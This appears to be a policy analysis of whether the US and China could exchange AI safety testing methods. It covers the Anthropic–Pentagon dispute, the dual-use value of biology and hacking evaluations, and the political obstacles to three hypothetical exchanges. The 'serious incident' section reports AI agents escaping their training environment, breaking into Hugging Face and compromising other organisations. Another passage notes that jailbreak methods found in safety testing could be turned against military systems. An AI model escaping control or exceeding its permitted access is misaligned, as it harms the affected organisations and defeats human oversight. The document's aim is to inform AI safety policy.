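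Some Chinese accounts are as imprecise as the American ones. *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*, from Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, discusses a Chinese essay that contrasts right-wing American investors with DeepSeek's "human-centered" approach. Ding thought such comparisons too crude and has written elsewhere about how Chinese thinkers misread American technology strategy.

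### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its remaining restrictions on Claude and allow "all lawful uses". The following January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar clause into every AI contract. In his strategy memo, quoted in a University of Oxford analysis, he argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

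Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February Hegseth gave him three days to drop the remaining restrictions. If he refused, the Pentagon would either label the company a supply chain risk, cutting it off from defence business, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused, and Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

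The courts have since disagreed about the Pentagon's actions. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, made under another law, so the Pentagon may keep excluding Claude from its work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Lawfare's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* considered a rehearing likely.

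The dispute shows that an American developer can refuse its own military, sue and win at least once. Many Chinese observers see no equivalent at home, according to ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, because China never pretended that companies could set their own limits on military use. But Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* reports that Hegseth's threat also led Chinese commentators to ask why anyone should trust American AI if Washington can compel access to it. American officials have long asked the same question about Chinese companies.

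The refusal was also narrow. Anthropic still accepted intelligence work and offensive hacking, and the California judge noted that the government was discussing sensitive uses of Mythos with the company while defending the ban. A Chinese official could fairly regard Anthropic as a military supplier, but not as one that does whatever the Pentagon wants. One Chinese column translated by ChinaTalk came close to this view, arguing that Amodei fears powerful AI in anyone's hands and "draws red lines in both directions".

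### Does testing together arm the rival?

Sceptics in both capitals can argue from these facts that no partner in the other country is reliably civilian, so anything its testers learn may reach its armed forces. On this view, joint testing arms the rival, because knowing how to test a dangerous ability helps an army build or use weapons.

The claim about partners is too strong as a description of Chinese laboratories, most of which have no known PLA contract, but it is still a sensible rule for planning. A Chinese tester could not refuse an order to share notes with the PLA, and a CAISI official could hardly keep theirs from the NSA. If each side assumes that the other's military will read everything, choosing a partner without defence contracts gives little protection, and the safety of an exchange depends on what the testers share.

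Skill in testing AI has some military value, whatever the tests cover. The contracts in the CSET study include technology for test and evaluation, because armies need to know whether a system works before they rely on it. But the general principles, such as repeating trials and varying the conditions, are already in textbooks. The risk comes from particular tests, and it differs greatly between biology and hacking.

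### A test for help with biological weapons

Suppose American and Chinese testers wanted to know whether a model helps beginners grow a dangerous virus. They could recruit 100 people without laboratory training, give half the model and the other half only a search engine, and have everyone practise on a harmless virus. If 5 of the 50 people without the model succeeded and 12 of the 50 with it, the model would have raised the success rate from 10 to 24 per cent.

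A rival army would learn from the method how to choose volunteers, pick a harmless substitute and count successes. Medical researchers design trials in much the same way, and none of this knowledge helps anyone make a weapon.

The army would learn from the score that a model makes amateurs somewhat more capable. That matters to a government worried about terrorists, but less to a state weapons programme, which would employ trained virologists. Both countries have also joined the 1972 convention that bans biological weapons, though each has questioned the other's compliance.

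The failures would be more sensitive. A detailed record would show where beginners without the model went wrong and which of the model's answers got other beginners past those points. The record could be dangerous if it were posted online, but it would teach an expert little.

The answer changes if the volunteers are experts. A trial of whether a model helps virologists make a virus spread more easily could produce knowledge that no weapons programme has yet, and the successful answers would be the most dangerous part. An exchange could include the trial with beginners but not the one with experts, since the two governments' common interest is in stopping terrorists.

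### A test of hacking ability

CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3's hacking ability on a simulated company network. To find out what a model can do in such a test, testers write software that lets it run commands, keep notes and try again after a mistake. This method is already part of a weapon, because a rival army could use the same software to attack a real network.

The test could also serve as training material. A computer can check whether an attack worked, so a developer can have a model attempt the task thousands of times and reward each success. The biology trial is much less useful for this because it needs human volunteers and weeks of laboratory work.

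The score reveals less. The PLA can download an open-weight model and test it without help. From a closed American model's score, Chinese planners could learn roughly what American forces could do with the model. That would help them set defence priorities, but it would not help them build anything.

The failures in a test record are the most valuable part to an army because they show which steps the model could not complete, and so what its developer should improve. If the model found an unknown flaw in real software during the test, anyone with the record could use that flaw until the software's maker fixed it. Published tests such as ExploitBench avoid part of this problem, since every army already has access to them.

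Weaknesses found in safety testing could also be exploited in military systems. If Chinese testers found a way to get past an American model's safeguards while asking about viruses, the same method might work on a Pentagon system built on that model. American testers who learned how to hijack a DeepSeek model might be able to disrupt the PLA's intelligence work. These methods would not always work on military versions, which can have different safeguards, as Anthropic's do. But when Amodei defended his limits to the Pentagon, he cited his company's knowledge of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and an enemy would want the same knowledge.

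The sceptics therefore have a strong argument against sharing unpublished hacking tests and working methods of defeating safeguards, but a weak one against sharing a trial of beginners in biology, even if the PLA reads the full report. They also leave out what a country's own testers would learn from the exchange, which might justify giving the rival a small benefit.

### The November understanding on military decisions

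Bessent has given the only detailed account of what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen about military AI, and it is ambiguous. In the interview that AsiaOne reported, he said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but he also described the rule as covering "major" military actions. If it covers only major actions, an AI system could break into a network or choose a minor target without anyone's approval.

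"Involved" is just as unclear, because it could mean operating a weapon directly or supervising it from outside. The Chinese scholar Zhu Qichao described a shift from the first role to the second in a 2025 article in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by late November neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

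Neither side had to concede much to reach the understanding. In February the Pentagon's spokesman had already said the Pentagon did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, and Jiang Bin's warning in March was consistent with that position. The understanding may still be useful, because officials in either country can cite it when they propose further talks. It could also give testers a topic to study, such as how often a human supervisor notices an AI system's mistake in time to stop it. They could study that in a civilian setting such as air traffic control.

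But the understanding covers only how armies use AI. The PLA could buy a targeting system from a private laboratory and comply fully, as long as an officer approved each strike, and the Pentagon could do the same with an American developer. Neither side would learn anything new about which laboratories work for the other's military. In the same interview, Bessent said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead.

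### Policy or technology?

Xi might not be able to remove much of the suspicion by abandoning fusion, because it may not come only from Chinese policy. Kania (2023), a co-author of the CNAS paper, testified to Congress that Beijing adopted fusion because commercial companies were replacing governments as the main source of innovation. Any army that wants the best AI now has to get it from these companies. Hegseth's contract clause is an American response to the same change, and the PLA would keep buying AI even if Beijing replaced or dropped its policy.

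The loose use of the label is a policy that leaders could change. An American president could tell officials to judge a Chinese laboratory by its contracts instead of its nationality, and Xi could name a testing body that accepts no PLA work. These steps would probably be enough for the beginners' trial in biology, where the main obstacle is fear of how the exchange would look.

They would not be enough for hacking, because the same software both measures an attack and carries it out. CAISI and UK AISI still share hacking tests, even though both work with their countries' security services. Their governments accept the risk because they are allies. Dual use prevents an exchange only between countries that expect to use the knowledge against each other, and the United States and China would expect that even if both governments stopped talking about fusion.

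## Three proposals tested against the constraints

Each constraint on a testing exchange blocks different activities, so one plan could go ahead while another failed. Three hypothetical plans help show which constraints matter most: comparing published results, exchanging unpublished biology tests, and swapping access to unreleased models.

The offices, rules and events that bear on these plans are on record. The judgments about which obstacle would stop each plan first are inferences from that record, because neither government is known to have proposed any of the plans in this form. Any judgment about what a later Congress, president or crisis would change is also an inference.

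### Comparing published results

Suppose CAISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory both gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the same 200 published biology questions, and the model answered 110 correctly for CAISI and 124 for the laboratory. Both teams would publish their scores and then meet to find out why they differed. If CAISI reran the test with the laboratory's instructions to the model and the score rose to 121, the instructions would account for 11 of the 14 extra correct answers. The teams could then check whether the number of attempts explained the other three.

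American export rules allow this because everything involved is public. The Wolf Amendment does not cover the Commerce Department. The director of NIST, who is also CAISI's acting head, could formally approve the meeting. In practice he would probably need the consent of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House. The Chinese laboratory would need permission from its supervisors and probably a sign that Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads the talks for Beijing, did not object.

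The most likely obstacle is in Washington. CAISI had stopped publishing its research by early November, so it would have no new results to compare. It could use its older reports, but officials who will not let CAISI publish are unlikely to send its staff to meet Chinese testers. A commerce secretary with White House support could change this in a day, so the constraint is contingent.

### Exchanging unpublished biology tests

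In the biology exchange, each side would explain how it runs a trial in which beginners try to grow a harmless virus, including how it scores partial success. Neither side would share the model's answers or the record of where the beginners failed.

American lawyers would have to check that the method contained nothing on the export control list, and security officials would want to see it too. If the Chinese partner was not on the Entity List, the Americans could probably remove any controlled details and go ahead without a licence.

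Chinese testers could not be sure in advance what the authorities would treat as secret, so a careful laboratory director would first want written approval from a ministry. Few officials would volunteer to sign it, and their reluctance would probably stop the biology exchange before American export law did. This constraint is durable by the standard that suits China, because even if Xi Jinping favoured talks in general, officials would keep refusing until someone senior approved this particular exchange.

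The Americans could avoid part of the problem by publishing their method. A Chinese laboratory could probably comment on NIST's draft guide to measuring uplift, like anyone else, but it would still need approval to describe an unpublished method of its own. If direct technical exchange looks too risky, Sheehan suggests discussing broader approaches to testing instead.

### Opening an unreleased model

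In the access swap, four Chinese testers would spend a week at an American developer's office, questioning an unreleased model while the company's staff watched. American testers would do the same at a Chinese developer. Both teams would leave with agreed scores but no copy of the model and no record of its answers.

The American developer would probably refuse. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access to Mythos. Anthropic's programme for sharing Mythos with defenders had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries by July, but it started without any Chinese institutions.

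Relations have worsened since then. On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies formally accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the copying, while Beijing called the accusation groundless. An American company that invited Chinese testers in after that would have difficulty justifying the decision in Washington.

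The company can keep refusing no matter who is president, because CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary. A new president could ask it to take part but would probably need a new law to compel it. Even if the company agreed, the Commerce Department could still forbid the visit, and that power is also likely to outlast Trump.

| Proposal | Approval in Washington | Approval in Beijing | What would stop it first | Durable? |
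|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published comparison | NIST's director; in practice also Lutnick, Bessent and the White House | The laboratory's supervisors; probably He Lifeng | Officials' reluctance to let CAISI publish or meet Chinese testers | No. A commerce secretary with White House support could end it |
| Biology exchange | As above, plus export control and security officials | As above, plus the responsible ministry and the secrecy authorities | Chinese secrecy approval, because testers cannot be sure what is secret | Yes. Officials would refuse by default until someone senior approved |
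| Access swap | The developer, the Commerce Department, probably NSA and the president | The developer, the commerce and science ministries, the security services and probably Xi | The American developer's refusal | Yes. It does not depend on the president, and Commerce could still block access |

### When the politics change

Each of the following changes assumes that everything else stays as it was in early December 2026.

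The new Congress that meets on 3 January 2027 would not change the approvals in the table, since none of the three plans needs a vote. It could weaken the obstacle to the published comparison. The likely Democratic committee chairs favour AI diplomacy with China, and they could publicly press Lutnick to explain why CAISI stopped publishing. The entries for the biology exchange and the access swap would stay the same, because congressional hearings cannot loosen Chinese secrecy rules or persuade a company to open its model.

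A lapse of the trade truce on 10 January would do more damage. In September Bessent said he had discussed with He whether they could reach "a bigger deal", but he did not promise one by the deadline, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). Bessent also complained that China was buying the soybeans it had promised but falling short on other farm products. China confirmed its side of the extension only on 9 November, a day before the truce would have run out (AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026)).

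If the truce ended, He's consent would probably become a new first obstacle to the published comparison, because He could withhold it to put pressure on Bessent. Kimmel recalls in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that in a 2022 dispute over Taiwan, China suspended climate talks as well as military and law enforcement dialogues. The new obstacle would also be contingent, since the two governments could revive the truce as easily as they extended it. The biology exchange would need He's consent too, so it could stall before it reached the secrecy authorities. The American developer would still be the first to refuse the access swap.

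A different president in January 2029 would replace nearly everyone in the table's Washington column except the developers. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that as long as the two of them were in charge, "we are never going to have a problem" (Ng). He meant to reassure Xi, but the remark also suggests how much depends on the two men. A new commerce secretary could let CAISI publish and travel, or could stop a comparison that was going well. The first obstacle to the biology exchange is in Beijing, and the first obstacle to the access swap is in a company's boardroom, so a change of president would not change either.

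### A serious incident

Several AI incidents have happened without ending the talks. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents escaped from their training environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models. Anthropic found that its own models had compromised three other organisations in the same month. Google's Gemini and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 later went beyond the limits of safety tests, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*. Trump and Xi still agreed on an incident channel in September. The incidents may have encouraged them to agree, though Bessent had been talking about AI guardrails with China since May.

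None of these incidents was an attack by one government on the other, and an incident that looked like one could have the opposite effect. Kimmel writes that when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis line, and the Chinese army did not connect the call. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that an alert system could work without mutual trust because it rests on shared vulnerabilities. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, questioned whether the two sides would use it effectively, and the balloon episode supports his doubt.

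The published comparison would become easier to approve after an accident that nobody blamed on the other side, especially if the cause was an open-weight model that both teams could download. A biological accident might persuade a senior Chinese official to sign for the biology exchange. That would remove the exchange's first obstacle but leave the law unchanged. A hacking accident would give officials little reason to sign.

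An accident would probably make the access swap harder. Some of this summer's trouble began during tests, so a developer would worry about something going wrong while foreign visitors were in the room.

An accident could also reduce the number of models available for comparison. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) warns that incidents caused by powerful open-weight models would probably bring a public backlash in both countries. If Beijing responded by keeping new models closed, testers could still compare results on the copies they already had, but those models would soon be out of date.

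### An espionage scandal

The scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a woman alleged to be a Chinese intelligence asset gives some evidence of what a spy case would do. Mollman and Feldman's *Democrats React to Nvidia Shock as They Prepare for Power* found no public evidence that Huang knew of her alleged ties or changed his views on exports because of her.

The scandal did not stop the dialogue. Five days after three committee chairmen first wrote to Huang about the scandal, Bessent announced that he expected an exchange of testing practices, and the Shenzhen summit took place a week after Huang resigned. Congress concentrated on Nvidia and chips. *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that a proposed amendment to the Senate's defence bill would ban exports of some very powerful chips to countries of concern. The chairman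 of the Senate Banking Committee also called Lutnick to testify on 10 December about the Commerce Department's role. Lutnick is therefore likely to be more cautious about anything involving China, including a trip by CAISI's staff.

A spy case involving the testers would be much worse. Suspicion could end the contact without proof of a leak, as it did with the nuclear laboratories' exchange in 1999. If Congress then added the Commerce Department to the Wolf Amendment, the published comparison would face a lasting obstacle, even though its testers had no secrets to give away.

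An American ban would leave the first obstacles to the biology exchange and the access swap in place. It would also stop CAISI from taking part in either, even if Chinese officials and the developers later changed their minds.

### Making an exchange last

Analysts have suggested several ways to protect an exchange from such changes, most commonly keeping the subject narrow. Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends starting with how to test models for extreme risks, since both countries' tests are new and mostly unstandardised. A narrow subject would avoid disputes over trade, censorship and military rivalry, which have derailed other talks.

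Kimmel, a former American diplomat, tried to find out which narrow subjects would work. He asked seven former US officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six people involved in unofficial talks on AI safety, to rate 12 topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility and for value. Chemical, biological and nuclear threats, risks from non-state groups, and controls on what models reveal about biology all ranked near the top when he combined the two ratings.

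The former officials were much less hopeful than the others. They gave productive talks a better than even chance on only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software. Kimmel chose most of the 13 people through his own contacts, so the numbers are only a rough guide. But the gap between the two groups is a useful warning, because the former officials have experience of official talks.

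One objection to a narrow agenda is that it could leave out the largest dangers. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wanted the September talks to cover loss of control and ways to slow AI development. Beijing may want a wider agenda too. Before the May summit, China's ambassador in Washington spoke of a "race to the top" on safety and of checking the brakes before setting off, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Sceptics in Washington object that China could use even narrow talks to look responsible while changing nothing. This risk matters less for an exchange of methods, which does not depend on Chinese promises.

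The Wire China proposal focuses on open-weight models, which testers could study without asking a developer for access or applying for an export licence. Beijing might see the talks as an attempt to make Chinese companies close their models, and MacCarthy and Schonander advise Washington not to use the talks for that purpose. Comparing test results would be safer than discussing release policy, though a bad result could still lead to that discussion.

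Another proposal is to keep the talks separate from chip controls, so that a trade dispute would not end the talks. Some supporters of tighter controls accept this separation. MacCarthy and Schonander cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants stricter controls but does not think they would rule out cooperation on safety. However, the proposal depends on both governments keeping the subjects apart, and either one can link them again.

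MacCarthy and Schonander propose regular meetings of technical experts, with senior officials also present. This might help an exchange survive an election, because career scientists often stay when political appointees leave. Asia Society also stresses continuity, and suggests watching whether China includes Zeng Yi, who runs a Beijing institute on AI safety and has advised the United Nations. The objection is that experts cannot commit their governments to anything. CAISI, which lost two directors in 2026, has also not offered much continuity.

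Working through third countries would be less politically damaging than inviting Chinese officials to Washington, and American staff would not risk being stopped from leaving China. MacCarthy and Schonander think the talks could eventually grow into a network of specialised officials from many countries. But the main legal limits would still apply to a meeting in London. Unpublished American methods would come under export rules, and Chinese testers would need permission to travel and to share their work.

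The choice of organisation could also be a problem, because each government might distrust a forum that the other had helped to set up. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, says some people in Washington see China's new World AI Cooperation Organization as a response to Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains.

Lim and Kok point out that companies have had little part in the plans for an alert system. Kimmel suggests that Washington ask for public comments on the AI talks, as it did for the US–China Board of Trade, so that developers and scientists can say what they need. This might make developers less likely to refuse a modest request. It would do little for the access swap, because being consulted will not change the mind of a company that fears copying. Harjani expects companies on both sides to keep pressing for an advantage.

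Unofficial meetings of scientists depend least on who is in power. Meetings between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University helped prepare the way for the Geneva talks and continued after the official channel lapsed, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*. Sheehan suggests using such meetings for less sensitive subjects. *International AI safety dialogues*, by the think tank IAPS, advises organisers to find non-partisan funding and avoid negotiation so that neither side sees the meetings as biased.

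Scientists could carry out the published comparison this way without CAISI, and a change of president would not stop them. A university team in each country could download the same model and run the same questions. The teams could not promise that either government would act on the results, and Chinese participants would still have to follow secrecy and travel rules. If the meetings succeeded enough for officials to notice, the officials might start deciding who could attend.
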